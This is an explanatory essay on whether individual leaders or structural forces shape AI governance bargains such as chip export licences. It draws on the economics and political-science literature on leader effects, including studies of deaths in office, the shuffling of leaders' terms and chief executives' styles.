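# How much individual personalities shape AI governance outcomes compared with structural forces

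## What does it mean for a person, not circumstances, to decide an outcome?

AI governance covers the laws, licences, contracts and informal understandings that determine who may build, sell and use advanced AI. A small number of people negotiate much of it: heads of government, their ministers and advisers, and the chief executives of a few AI and chip companies. Scholars have long argued about how much such people shape events and how much they do what anyone in their place would have done.

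In April 2025 the United States began requiring Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Donald Trump, Nvidia announced that it would receive the licences. One explanation is that Huang persuaded Trump. Another is that most presidents would have allowed the sales, because the United States needed Chinese rare-earth minerals and Chinese chipmakers were winning customers in China.

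The first telling rests on two individuals and what they thought of each other. The second rests on structure, meaning the conditions any office-holder would face: institutions, markets, technology, rivals and the balance of power. Both can be partly true, so it helps to define what a person must do to count as having made the difference.

### The difference another person would have made

A leader effect is the difference in an outcome caused by having one person in a post rather than another who could plausibly have held it. This is a counterfactual comparison between what happened and what would have happened if the other person had held the same post at the same time, under the same conditions.

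Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, gives the general form. Let C1 be the actual cause, C0 the alternative, W the background conditions and E the level of the outcome. The strength of the cause is then:

E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W)

When the outcome either happens or does not, E is its probability. Suppose the H20 licences had an 80% chance of being granted under Trump and would have had a 50% chance under another president facing the same trade dispute. The leader effect would be 30 percentage points.

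The answer depends heavily on which other president is used for comparison. Northcott compares this to sport, where the effect of a substitution depends partly on which player comes off. Trump has to be compared with another president because somebody would have held the office. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* (2017), describes testing US presidents against their "most plausible contender". Nye concluded that Theodore Roosevelt mostly affected the timing of America's rise. In Nye's view, structural forces would probably have produced some form of American primacy in the twentieth century whoever governed, but leaders strongly affected its timing and type.

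The outcome needs to be specified as carefully as the alternative person. Northcott imagines a government with 30 possible policies, five of them radical. Investors threaten to withdraw their money, which rules out the radical five, and a minister then picks one of the remaining 25. The country got a conventional policy rather than a radical one because of the investors, and it got this conventional policy rather than another because of the minister. Neither cause is deeper in general. Similarly, rivalry with China may explain why the United States controls chip exports at all, while a particular president explains why one chip went on sale in a particular month on particular terms. In many disputes about personality in AI policy, people are explaining different outcomes.

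Even with both terms fixed, the counterfactual can be hard to judge. Nye thought that a President Al Gore would probably not have invaded Iraq. Dawisha (2013), in *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, reviewed a book on that question by the political scientist Frank Harvey and was persuaded that Gore would very probably have followed a similar policy. Harvey's answer deserves more weight than its unfamiliarity might suggest, because he assembled a great deal of evidence while Nye gives his judgement in a sentence. Dawisha's field, however, is the Middle East and not US foreign policy. Political scientists writing for Good Authority concede that we cannot re-run the same situation with a different leader. Northcott replies that a question can be hard to answer and still have an answer. In practice, this means stating leader effects as probabilities and naming the alternative person.

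### Greenstein's two questions

In the late 1960s the political scientist Fred Greenstein divided claims about individuals into two questions. The first, action dispensability, is whether the outcome would have differed without this person's action. The second, actor dispensability, is whether another person in the same position would have acted differently. There is a leader effect only if the answer to both questions is yes.

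An action can decide an outcome even if anyone in the same position would have taken it, and a person can act unusually without changing the outcome. If an export licence needs the president's signature, the sale depends on the president signing. But if every plausible president would have signed, the leader effect is zero. Conversely, a senator with unusual convictions may give a speech against an AI bill that no colleague would have given, and the bill may still pass by 80 votes. Press accounts of AI deals, which report who called whom and who signed, tend to be good evidence of whether an action mattered but weak evidence of whether someone else would have acted differently.

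Economists make the same division. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) model a country's growth with one term for how strongly leaders affect it and another for how closely successive leaders resemble each other. They point out that when successors are very alike, comparing growth before and after a change of leader may show no effect, even if leadership matters a great deal.

Successors resemble each other partly because of leader filtration, the screening of candidates before they reach power. Parties screen candidates when they choose nominees, and company boards do so when they appoint chief executives. A board that considers only people with the same career and view of the market will get much the same decisions from whomever it picks. An outsider who escapes the screening is more likely to act differently.

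### Personality, beliefs, office and relationship

People often attribute things to personality that have other sources. Kaarbo's *Personality and International Politics* (2018) uses the word for individual differences among leaders, and lists separately their beliefs about politics, images of other countries, attitudes to risk and misperceptions. For AI bargains, it helps to distinguish four things.

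- Personality is a person's lasting temperament and style, such as a need for control or a readiness to distrust others.
- Beliefs are what the person takes to be true. Two calm and cautious presidents may still disagree about China because one thinks the danger lies in how China is governed and the other looks only at what it does abroad.
- The powers of the office belong to whoever holds it. Discretion is the part of those powers that the holder can use without another body's consent.
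- A relationship exists between two particular people. A relationship effect is the difference caused by how those two regard each other, beyond what each would do with anyone else. Rapport is narrower: mutual liking, attention and ease between negotiators. It may or may not include trust.

An episode from the Seven Years' War shows how these combine. In January 1762, Prussia was close to defeat by France, Austria and Russia when the Russian czarina Elizabeth, who detested Prussia, died. Her successor, Peter, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, and immediately made peace and ordered the Russian armies home (Byman and Pollack, 2001, *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*). Peter's admiration for Frederick was personal, but his power to recall the armies came with the throne, and Elizabeth had used the same power to fight. If Peter had been a Russian colonel, his admiration would have changed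 nothing. Byman and Pollack admit that the case is extreme.

The distinction can affect whether a policy survives a change in leadership. If a president approves chip sales to China because he or she believes China should stay dependent on American technology, the next head of Nvidia will get the same licences. But the next head may not get them if the president approved the sales out of friendship with the current one.

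### Three images

Waltz (1959) gives the standard classification of these explanations in *Man, the State, and War*. He sorts political philosophers' views on the major causes of war into three "images". In the first, the causes lie within man; in the second, within the structure of the separate states; and in the third, within the state system, in which no authority stands above governments to settle their quarrels.

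All three can explain the same AI decision. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

| Image | Where the explanation starts | How it would explain the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| First | Individuals | Particular officials, among them the national security adviser Jake Sullivan, were convinced that America needed the largest possible lead in chips |
| Second | The state | US law lets the executive branch restrict exports without a new vote in Congress, and both parties favoured a hard line on China |
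| Third | The system of states | Two rivals with no authority above them must each fear the military use of the other's technology |

Waltz used "first image" mostly to mean human nature, the selfishness or aggression that all people share. He objected that something constant cannot explain why there is war in one year and peace in another. Byman and Pollack answer that people are not all alike. A few are reckless, a few are very restrained, and it matters which of them holds power. This is a good answer, and it is why the first image now usually refers to differences between leaders.

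Byman and Pollack also say that Waltz rejects the first image. That is true of his preferred explanation of war, but in the book's closing pages he gives the first image a role. He treats the third image as the framework within which states act, and uses the first and second to explain the forces that drive policy within it. The first two are needed to identify those forces, and the third to judge how much they matter. For AI, competition between states may limit what any leader can safely do and still leave several courses open.

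### The older quarrel

The argument is much older than political science, and Jones and Olken set out its main positions. Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian historian, saw history as largely the work of a few exceptional individuals. Military historians still lean that way. John Keegan held that the lives of six men, among them Lenin, Hitler and Churchill, contain the political history of the twentieth century. Leo Tolstoy held nearly the opposite view, that so-called great men are labels people attach afterwards to events beyond any individual's influence. Karl Marx allowed leaders a little more influence. He thought they choose, but from options that history has already fixed, and with less freedom than they suppose.

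The sociologist Max Weber took a middle position. He thought a charismatic leader could matter a great deal, but only where neither the bureaucracy nor settled social norms stood in the way. His claim has an advantage over the other three because it is conditional, so researchers can use it to judge where to expect leader effects and where not to. It also fits Jones and Olken's results best, since they found that changes of leader altered growth in autocracies but not in democracies.

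### Why there is no single percentage

When both people and structure matter, we usually can't say what proportion of an outcome is due to each, such as whether the H20 decision was 30% personality or 70%, because the causes interact. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first printed in 1974, illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each one laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare their contributions by measuring volumes of mortar and brick.

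Researchers often avoid this problem by taking many cases and measuring how much of the variation in outcomes goes with variation in one cause. The geneticist Lewontin showed that, for genes and environments, the resulting share depends on which genes and environments are in the sample. The same would apply to leaders. Personality would have a small share in a sample of AI laws from parliaments where many parties must agree, and a large one in a sample of decisions that presidents made alone. Nye mentions estimates of 10% or 15% from companies and laboratory experiments, but warns that those are highly structured situations.

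Northcott is less pessimistic and argues that we can weigh causes even when they interact. His example, with figures invented for illustration, is the Nazi rise to power. With mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism all present, the probability of a Nazi government is 0.8. Without unemployment it falls to 0.1, without the charisma to 0.2, and without the anti-Semitism to 0.3. The strength of each cause is the drop in probability when it is removed, which gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These add up to 1.8, far more than the 0.8 to be explained. We can therefore say how much difference each cause made with the others in place, but we cannot treat those differences as shares of the total. This puts Northcott closer to Lewontin than he first appears.

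Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the law lets the president alone license AI chip exports. President A would approve a sale with probability 0.9 and President B with probability 0.3, so the leader effect is 0.6. Now suppose the law also requires the consent of a hostile Congress. The probabilities fall to 0.15 and 0.10, and the leader effect shrinks to 0.05. The presidents' characters are the same, but the law has added a veto player, a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy, and so has removed the discretion that made the larger effect possible. A large leader effect therefore often depends on the rules as well as the leader.

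### The two kinds of AI-state bargain

Much of AI policy takes the form of AI-state bargains, which are tacit or written agreements between a government and an AI or chip company, or between two governments, on the terms for building, selling or using AI. Each bargain has a bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to having no deal. If a government would allow a sale in return for at least 10% of the revenue, and the company would pay up to 30%, the range runs from 10% to 30%. Structural forces mostly determine the two ends of the range. Individuals can affect where in the range the parties settle, or whether they fail to reach a deal even though one was possible.

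In a bargain between a company and a government, the government holds the legal power. It grants export licences and building permits, enforces competition law, awards contracts and can bar a supplier from public work. The company has the chips or models, the engineers who make them, and knowledge that officials often lack. It can refuse to supply, invest elsewhere or go to court. The government has the advantage of being able to change the law, but independent courts can make both sides follow it. A chief executive also answers to a board, although some founders have enough votes to ignore theirs.

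Bargains between governments have no such judge. The United States has advanced chip designs, China has rare-earth minerals, and both have large markets. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the Gulf states have money, land and energy for data centres. Each side can withhold what it has, and a deal lasts as long as both sides find it worth keeping. Many agreements mix the two kinds. For example, the large AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025 required the governments to agree on access to chips, and American companies to want to sell and use them.

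### Four tests for a single case

Since nobody can replay a bargain with different people, a claim about one case needs indirect checks. Four are useful.

- **Timing:** did the outcome change after the person arrived or the two people met, or was it already on its way?
- **Comparison:** what happened in similar cases that lacked this person or this relationship?
- **Substitution:** what would the most plausible replacement have done?
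- **Persistence:** did the outcome last once the person had left or the relationship had soured?

The substitution test bears most directly on the definition of a leader effect, but it also leaves the most room for guesswork, which the other three tests help limit. Timing alone is weak evidence, because leaders often meet when a deal is already near.

Persistence is the easiest sign to misread. A policy that collapses when its author leaves probably depended on that author. A policy that survives may have had structural causes, or one person may have changed the structure for their successors. Catherine soon removed her husband, Peter III, from the Russian throne, but the allies never recovered the advantage over Prussia that they lost when he made peace.

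## How large are the measured effects of leaders on countries and companies?

A researcher studying a single bargain can only estimate what the most plausible replacement would have done. Data on hundreds of leaders allow a better test, which is whether outcomes change more when the leader changes than at other times. Economists and political scientists have run this test mostly on economic growth and company accounts, because both have long yearly records.

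### Why a leader's record misleads

The US economy grew by more than 6% a year in Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other postwar president. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) ask how much of such a record is due to the leader and how much to chance.

Growth rates vary from year to year for reasons unconnected with who governs, including errors in the statistics. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, measured how much this distorts leaders' records. They simulated leaders with known effects on growth, gave them the terms of office of real leaders and added realistic noise. They then estimated each leader's effect from average growth in office. The typical error was 3.2 percentage points a year. Assuming that all leaders were equally good would have produced a typical error of only 1.5 points.

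Researchers can also mistake slow trends for the effects of leaders. A city may gain jobs for 20 years because people are moving to its region, and every mayor in those years will seem to have done well. When Berry and Fowler randomly shuffled the terms of mayors in large US cities, the fictitious terms still appeared to explain an average of 61% of the variation in employment.

Results also affect who stays in office. Easterly and Pennings found that when growth was one percentage point lower, the chance that a country changed its leader that year was half a percentage point higher. If voters remove a president after a recession that nobody in government caused, growth will probably return to normal under the successor, who will then look like the better manager.

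### Fifty-seven deaths in office

Economic conditions can affect when leaders leave office, so Jones and Olken studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of these deaths should be unrelated to the economy, and Jones and Olken found that earlier growth did not predict it.

In records covering 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, 105 leaders died in office. The study excluded 28 assassinations because they may have political or economic causes. Of the remaining 77 deaths, 57 had enough growth data to compare the years before and after. These leaders were about eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise similar.

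In some cases, growth changed sharply after the leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. In Mozambique, Samora Machel nationalised private land, set up a one-party state and faced a guerrilla war. Output shrank by 7.7% a year until he died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4% a year afterwards. Jones and Olken warn that such cases may be coincidences, and growth hardly changed in many of the 57 cases. They therefore needed a test that used all the deaths together.

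For each death they took average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Let σ be the ordinary year-to-year noise in a country's growth, and T the number of years in each average. Even if leaders made no difference, the two averages would differ by chance, and the variance of the difference would be 2σ²/T. Jones and Olken divided each squared change by this amount and averaged the results:

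J = average of [(growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/T)]

If J is 1, growth changes no more when a leader dies than it does at other times. A J above 1 means that something extra happens, and its size gives an estimate of how much leaders differ:

θ² = (J − 1) × σ² ÷ [T × (1 − ρ)]

Here θ is the difference in yearly growth associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality. If quality follows a bell curve, about one leader in six is more than one standard deviation above the average. The last term, ρ, is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next.

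As a hypothetical example, if J is 1.45, yearly noise is 5 points, T is five years, and the quality of successive leaders is unrelated (ρ = 0), then θ² = 0.45 × 25 ÷ 5 = 2.25, and θ is 1.5 points of growth a year. If ρ were 0.5, the same J would imply a θ of 2.1, because growth changes less when leaders resemble their successors, so the measured change understates the effect of leaders.

Jones and Olken calculated a θ of 1.47 from the real figures, a J of 1.312 and yearly noise of about 6 points. This is a large effect, because a country that grew 1.5 percentage points faster each year for ten years would end up about 16% richer.

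The evidence for this effect is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a J this high would still occur about 6% of the time. Jones and Olken also ranked the change around each death against other changes in the same country's history, which requires fewer assumptions, and by that method the probability was 2%. Both results became stronger when they excluded leaders who had served less than two years. When they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual, as expected if the deaths caused the changes.

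Berry and Fowler object that an unexpected death may disrupt a government no matter who takes over. They cite work by Besley and colleagues in which growth was 0.2 points a year lower, on average, in the five years after such a change. A general slump of that size is much too small to produce the result. With noise of 6 points, every death would have to lower growth by about 2.1 points a year to raise J to 1.312, but Jones and Olken found an average fall of only 0.1 points. Disruption could still account for part of the effect if it was severe in some countries and absent in others. When Jones and Olken left out one or two more years after each death, J barely changed, though the result of the ranking test weakened.

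### Which countries and which policies

Jones and Olken are best known for finding that leaders affect growth more in autocracies than in democracies, a difference the average doesn't show. They used Polity IV, a dataset that scores how democratic countries are, to divide the leaders by regime in the year before each death. For 29 autocrats J was 1.621, which implies that one standard deviation of leader quality changes annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. For 22 democratic leaders it was 1.000, the value expected from chance alone. Among the autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties, but that comparison is based on nine deaths.

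They then applied the ranking test to particular policies.

- **Monetary policy.** Inflation changed unusually after leaders died, and a change as marked would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. The effect came from autocracies.
- **Fiscal policy.** The results for government spending were mixed. One test showed large changes after the deaths of autocrats and the other showed little.
- **Trade policy.** The growth of trade showed no clear change overall. Tariff records existed for only 16 of the 57 deaths and showed nothing either.
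- **Conflict.** Neither wars between states nor civil wars became unusually more or less common. Because wars are rare, Jones and Olken warn that they might have missed an effect.

The finding on inflation makes the one on growth more believable, since it points to something leaders did. The finding on conflict is harder to interpret. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones 2008) summarises a second study by the same two economists, which shows that violent changes of leader can have political consequences that a growth series would not capture. The economists compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that the leader survived. They counted only those in which the attacker discharged a weapon, because whether the leader survives is then largely a matter of luck. Countries moved to democracy at three times the background rate after an autocrat was killed,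 but institutions did not change after a democratic leader was killed.

This is the best evidence that removing one person can change the rules under which later leaders govern. But it measures the difference between successful and failed assassination attempts, and failed attempts can have effects too. If some rulers who survive respond by tightening their grip on power, part of the difference comes from that response rather than from the deaths of other rulers.

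### Shuffling the order of leaders

Deaths in office are rare, and researchers often cannot find out why a mayor or company head left. Berry and Fowler devised a four-step test that uses every leader and needs only the dates of service.

1. Take a yearly outcome, such as growth, and calculate how much of its variation goes with who was in office. The measure is r-squared, which runs from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).
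2. Shuffle the order in which the leaders of each country served, keeping each one's term the same length and in one piece.
3. Calculate r-squared again for the false order.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often a false order gives a higher r-squared than the true one. That proportion is the p-value, the probability of so good a fit if leaders made no difference.

Suppose leader A serves two years and leader B one, and the outcomes in the three years are 3, 3 and 1. In the true order, A has both 3s and B has the 1. We can predict the outcome exactly from who was in office, so r-squared is 1.

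The only other order puts B first. B then has a 3, while A has a 3 and a 1, which average 2. The squared distances of the outcomes from each leader's own average add up to 2, and their squared distances from the overall average of 2.33 add up to 2.67. R-squared is therefore 1 − 2/2.67, or 0.25. The true order fits much better, as it should if A was the better leader. But with only two possible orders, the true one would fit better half the time by chance, so the test needs many leaders. Their terms must also differ in length, because swapping A and B would have left r-squared unchanged if each had served two years.

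The false terms match the real ones in number and length, so noise and slow trends raise r-squared equally in both, on average. Any remaining gap suggests that leaders have an effect. Berry and Fowler could not rule out that results were affecting turnover, but they simulated leaders who had no effect and lost office as often after bad years as real leaders do. For world leaders, the test wrongly detected an effect 5.5% of the time, close to the 5% expected at its significance threshold.

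To turn the gap into an effect size, they simulated data with leader effects of known strength and looked for the strength that produced the same gap. The table shows some of their results. The strongest effect they simulated was 30%, so an entry of 30% may be an underestimate.

| Office and outcome | r-squared, true order | Average r-squared, shuffled | p-value | Estimated share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
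| World leaders, growth | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.003 | 24% |
| – countries always autocratic | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.053 | 23% |
| – countries that changed regime | 0.278 | 0.240 | 0.006 | 26% |
| – countries always democratic | 0.389 | 0.391 | 0.506 | 0% |
| US governors, income per head | 0.166 | 0.154 | 0.239 | 16% |
| US governors, state revenue | 0.432 | 0.152 | below 0.001 | 30% |
| US governors, property crime | 0.182 | 0.166 | 0.038 | 18% |
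| US mayors, employment | 0.608 | 0.606 | 0.429 | 7% |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.411 | 0% |
| Chief executives, cash holdings | 0.169 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 22% |

For world leaders, Berry and Fowler multiply the 24% by the standard deviation of growth, 6.0 points, and conclude that a leader one standard deviation above the average adds about 1.5 points a year. They note that this is nearly identical to Jones and Olken's figure, but the two estimates are less close than this suggests. If the 24% is a share of the variance, which is what r-squared measures, the right multiplier is its square root, which gives 2.9 points. Their description of the simulations suggests a different scale, on which the effect would be about 1.8 points and leaders would account for only about 9% of the variance. Both studies find a substantial effect on growth, but these figures don't establish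 its precise size.

The results for US states are the most useful for thinking about policy. Governors differed in how much revenue they raised, how much federal aid they obtained and how much property crime their states had. Berry and Fowler found weaker evidence that governors affected total spending and violent crime, and no reliable effect on incomes or employment. Party did not explain the differences, since removing the average gap between Democrats and Republicans left the estimates virtually unchanged. Apparently, one governor can tax and spend quite differently from another of the same party without making the state noticeably richer or poorer.

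Berry and Fowler found no effect of mayors on any outcome they measured: income, employment, the number and pay of city workers, or crime. The result was the same in cities where the mayor has more independent authority. But the data for mayors were among the weakest, and the test does not reliably detect effects as small as 5% of the variation in any case. Mayors may therefore differ a little despite a high p-value.

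Leader filtration could also explain the result for mayors, as Berry and Fowler suggest it may for democracies. Replacing one of these leaders with a random citizen could still have large effects.

### Which leaders made the difference?

Jones and Olken, like Berry and Fowler, tested whether leaders as a group differ, but their tests could not show whether a particular president or prime minister was good for growth. Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate this for as many national leaders as they could, using growth figures from 1951 to 2014. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the same region in the same years and with growth under the country's other leaders. They then discounted each leader's record more heavily the noisier or shorter it was.

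Easterly and Pennings had complete figures for 646 leaders who had served at least three years, and for 602 of them (93%) they could not distinguish the leader's effect from zero. This is consistent with the earlier studies. Easterly and Pennings estimated that one standard deviation of leader quality corresponded to 1.33 percentage points of growth a year, close to the 1.47 estimated from deaths in office. The effects exist, but the yearly noise in growth is several times larger. They calculate that if this noise were 1 point instead of 5, about 40% of leaders would have effects distinguishable from zero.

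The 44 leaders who did stand out are an odd group. Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until 1980, ranks first, with an estimated 3.3 extra percentage points of growth a year. Raoul Cédras, the general whose 1991 overthrow of Haiti's elected president led to trade sanctions, ranks last. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, is not among the 44, because Chinese growth varied widely from year to year and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Junichiro Koizumi of Japan has a significant negative score, partly because he is compared with earlier prime ministers who governed during Japan's postwar boom.

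Easterly and Pennings calculate the uncertainty differently in the journal version, *Leader value added* (2025), so the count of 602 applies only to the 2020 paper.

The same difficulty arises outside economic growth. Berry and Fowler ran a similar analysis on American football coaches, who have a clear objective and a result every week. With data from only a coach's first four seasons, they could not show that any coach in the history of the National Football League was better than average, and a president who serves one four-year term provides even less evidence.

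Easterly and Pennings qualify the earlier finding on democracies but do not overturn it. Leaders of established democracies made up 27% of their sample and 36% of the leaders who had a detectable effect, so democratic leaders were no less likely than others to have one. This is mainly because growth is only about half as noisy in democracies, which makes an effect of a given size easier to detect. The estimated spread of leader quality was smaller in democracies, at 1.04 points against 1.35 elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance.

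A spread of 1.04 points is still well above zero, and it is hard to reconcile with the results from deaths in office. The formula given earlier predicts a J of about 1.8 with noise of 2.6 points, the level Easterly and Pennings found in democracies. The measured J for the 22 democratic leaders who died was 1.000. Some of the conflict comes from different definitions of democracy. Easterly and Pennings count as established democracies only countries with a very high average score over the whole period, while Jones and Olken count any country that scored above zero in the year before the death. Growth was probably noisier in many of those countries, which would make an effect of this size harder to detect. Berry and Fowler used a third definition, countries that had been democracies throughout, and found no effect. Democratic leaders probably affect growth less than autocrats do, but the evidence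 is too weak to conclude that they have no effect.

### Chief executives

Early research on companies claimed larger effects. Many studies calculated how much of the variation in a measure such as profit could be explained by the industry, the company and the year, and then added the identity of the chief executive. They attributed the extra variation explained, which was typically large, to the chief executive. These studies are open to the objection that Berry and Fowler illustrated with the mayors. If a company does well for ten years because its market is growing, whoever is in charge during those years will seem to explain the success.

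In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) separated the effects of managers from those of companies by following just over 500 top managers who had worked for at least three years at each of two or more large US companies between 1969 and 1999. The sample included chief executives, finance directors and division heads. If two companies each make more acquisitions than usual under the same manager, the tendency probably comes from the manager.

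Bertrand and Schoar first accounted for lasting differences between companies and for changes in each company's circumstances. Adding managers' identities to the analysis then raised the share of variation in company decisions it explained by a little over four percentage points on average, after a correction for the number of variables. The increase was larger for some decisions, especially acquisitions, diversification, dividends and cost-cutting. They also found that managers had consistent styles. Managers who bought many other companies tended to spend less on equipment and research. Those with a business degree were more aggressive on average, and older generations were more cautious.

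A company's behavior can reflect its manager's style for two reasons. Managers may impose their own preferences where the board is weak, or the board may decide that the company needs to expand and then look for someone who likes to expand. In the second case the leader effect could be close to zero, because the board would have hired someone similar if that candidate had declined. Bertrand and Schoar did not set out to decide between the two explanations. But they found that managers with better results were more common in better-governed companies, which suggests that boards choose some managers for their style.

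Berry and Fowler also applied their shuffling test to the chief executives of nearly 600 US companies from 1970 onwards, using nine of the same measures. Only the effect on cash holdings was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 37% of the time. The test had more statistical power here than for world leaders, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference. They conclude either that there is little evidence that chief executives matter, or that companies are good enough at choosing and motivating them that most perform alike.

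Berry and Fowler's null result looks sound for profits. The true order of chief executives explained cash flow and both measures of return on assets slightly less well than the shuffled orders did. The results for how companies used their money were more mixed. Investment, borrowing and advertising showed no sign of an effect, but for selling and administrative costs, r-squared was 0.57 in the true order and 0.25 in the shuffled ones, with a p-value of 0.06. Calling all of this a null result therefore seems a little strong.

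The two pairs of researchers also looked for different effects. Bertrand and Schoar looked for habits that managers carry from one company to another, while Berry and Fowler looked for changes within one company when a new chief executive takes over. A real habit could be hard to detect in a single company's accounts. As Berry and Fowler point out, however, Bertrand and Schoar's correction deals with chance fits but not with trends, so some of the apparent effects of managers may come from the period in which they served.

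Like Bertrand and Schoar, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo followed managers between companies in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020, revised 2022). They found that individual managers help explain how exposed a company is to market-wide risks. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos offer a theory of how such differences arise. In their model, managers have limited attention and give it to the areas they know best. In a complex business this magnifies small differences in expertise, so two similar companies may end up behaving very differently.

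Sudden deaths nearly settled whether leaders matter for countries, but they are less conclusive for companies. In 1985 the accounting researchers Johnson, Magee, Nandu Nagarajan and Newman analysed how share prices react when executives die unexpectedly, and Jones lists their study among those suggesting that individuals matter in companies. A share price can respond within hours, which leaves little time for other causes to interfere. But the response reflects investors' opinion of the difference between the dead executive and the expected successor, together with any fear of disruption, and investors may believe in the importance of chief executives for the same reasons as everyone else.

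### What carries over to AI policy

These researchers studied growth, inflation, public finance, crime and company accounts, not AI governance. The company samples consist of large US firms from before the current AI boom. The estimates, such as 1.5 points of growth, can't be converted into the probability that a president will license a chip.

National growth depends on millions of people, and Jones and Olken chose it partly because it is hard for any individual to affect. Leaders have much more direct control over decisions such as granting an export licence, signing a bill or cancelling a contract. The evidence on US governors shows that people can differ in how they use such powers even when the effect on the wider economy is too small to detect. Who is president may therefore matter to AI policy even though democratic leaders have no clear effect on growth. But a leader who changes an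 AI policy does not necessarily change how fast the technology advances or which country leads in it.

Jones and Olken found no reliable effect of leaders on trade, the closest of these subjects to the export of AI chips. That result is only weak evidence about chip exports, because they measured the growth of a country's total trade and, for a few countries, its average tariffs. A decision to permit or block one product would barely change either.

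There are too few AI decisions to run a similar test on them. Berry and Fowler used 135 years of growth figures, and Jones and Olken used 57 leaders' deaths. The important AI bargains date from 2023 onwards and involve a handful of presidents, ministers and chief executives, most of whom have not yet been replaced. For now, the evidence on AI has to come from individual cases.

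## When do individuals matter most?

A single case is easier to judge if we know beforehand where one person is likely to make a difference. In the growth statistics, leaders had more effect in autocracies than in democracies. Political scientists who study particular leaders have proposed several other clues.

### Conditions that favour individuals

Byman and Pollack drew their hypotheses from the careers of rulers such as Napoleon, Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Ayatollah Khomeini. They expect leaders to matter more when power is concentrated, because fewer people can block or weaken a decision. The diplomat Friedrich von Gentz described such power in 1818 when he wrote of the Russian emperor, "What he dreams of at night he can carry out in the morning."

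Individuals also matter more when institutions are weak. An army, parliament or civil service with its own rules and leadership can delay a ruler or refuse to cooperate. Byman and Pollack doubt that a soldier of Napoleon's ability could shake Europe if he joined the French army today. But they think charisma can overcome even strong institutions. By 1982, for example, Iran had recovered the land Iraq had seized at the start of their war. Khomeini kept fighting for six more years in the hope of removing Saddam, although other leading Iranians had begun to oppose the war.

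Leaders also have more freedom when the pressures on them conflict or are unclear. Byman and Pollack's example is Margaret Thatcher's decision to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982. The Foreign Office advised against sending a task force, defence officials doubted that it could succeed, the Treasury worried about the cost, and the United States wanted a diplomatic settlement. This account illustrates Thatcher's discretion better than it illustrates conflicting pressures, but she was also under pressure to fight. The head of the navy told her that Britain could and should recover the islands, and many members of Parliament were furious about the invasion, so another prime minister might have sent the task force too.

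Individuals matter more when events move fast, because one person can act sooner than a parliament or a large bureaucracy. The Roman Republic gave dictators emergency powers for this reason. In the 1930s, Hitler exploited the disorder that the First World War and the Depression had left in Europe, playing the other powers off against each other while he took over Austria and Czechoslovakia.

Byman and Pollack offer these as hypotheses for others to test, and admit that they chose "easy" cases in which the individual's influence was obvious. Sceptics dispute even Hitler's importance. Williams reports the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's objection that other men like Hitler were waiting to take his place. Byman and Pollack can answer this well with the invasion of Russia in 1941. Hitler's senior commanders, including his chosen successor, Hermann Göring, opposed attacking Russia, at least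 until Britain had made peace.

### Jervis's doubts

Robert Jervis, who spent decades studying how leaders misread each other, was unsure how much the differences between leaders matter. In *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013), he found no clear evidence that differences between the American presidents since the Cold War explained much of the course of US foreign policy. This account of his conclusion comes from Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, whom he mentored, in a set of tributes that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

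One difficulty is that circumstances help to choose leaders. If people who lost their jobs to foreign competition vote for a candidate who promises tariffs, the tariffs may owe more to those voters than to the candidate, because the voters might otherwise have found another candidate who promised the same. Jervis raised this possibility about Trump's trade and immigration policies in *President Trump and IR Theory* (2017). He thought it explained Trump's position on Russia less well, since Trump's wish for better relations had probably lost him votes.

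A leader's rivals might also have made much the same choices. Dwight Eisenhower campaigned for president on rolling back Soviet power but, once in office, kept the existing policy of containing it. Jervis saw a greater difference between George W. Bush's early and late foreign policy than between Bush's late policy and Barack Obama's. Permanent officials contribute to this continuity because they supply most of the information and options a president receives.

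Emergencies can remove the remaining differences in how leaders act. When the "room is on fire", in Jervis's phrase, everyone runs for the door, whatever their personality. The political scientist Stephen Benedict Dyson cites this phrase alongside Greenstein, who accepts that leaders are also interchangeable in routine business. But many situations fall between these extremes, where several courses are reasonable and different leaders will often choose differently.

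Even extreme danger may leave people more choice than the image of a fire suggests. Casler and Yarhi-Milo recall Jervis's point that Winston Churchill warned of German aggression soon after Hitler took power, while Neville Chamberlain did not reach similar conclusions until March 1939. The danger eventually led both men to the same view, as a sceptic of individual influence would expect, but about six years apart.

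Emergencies also tend to move decisions to the top of government and loosen the usual restraints, according to research cited in *The Effects of Powerful Individuals*. A crisis can therefore reduce the number of options while giving one person more freedom to choose among them. Much depends on whether people agree about the danger. In AI policy, some officials think the main danger is falling behind China, while others think it is the technology itself, and these views can lead to opposite decisions.

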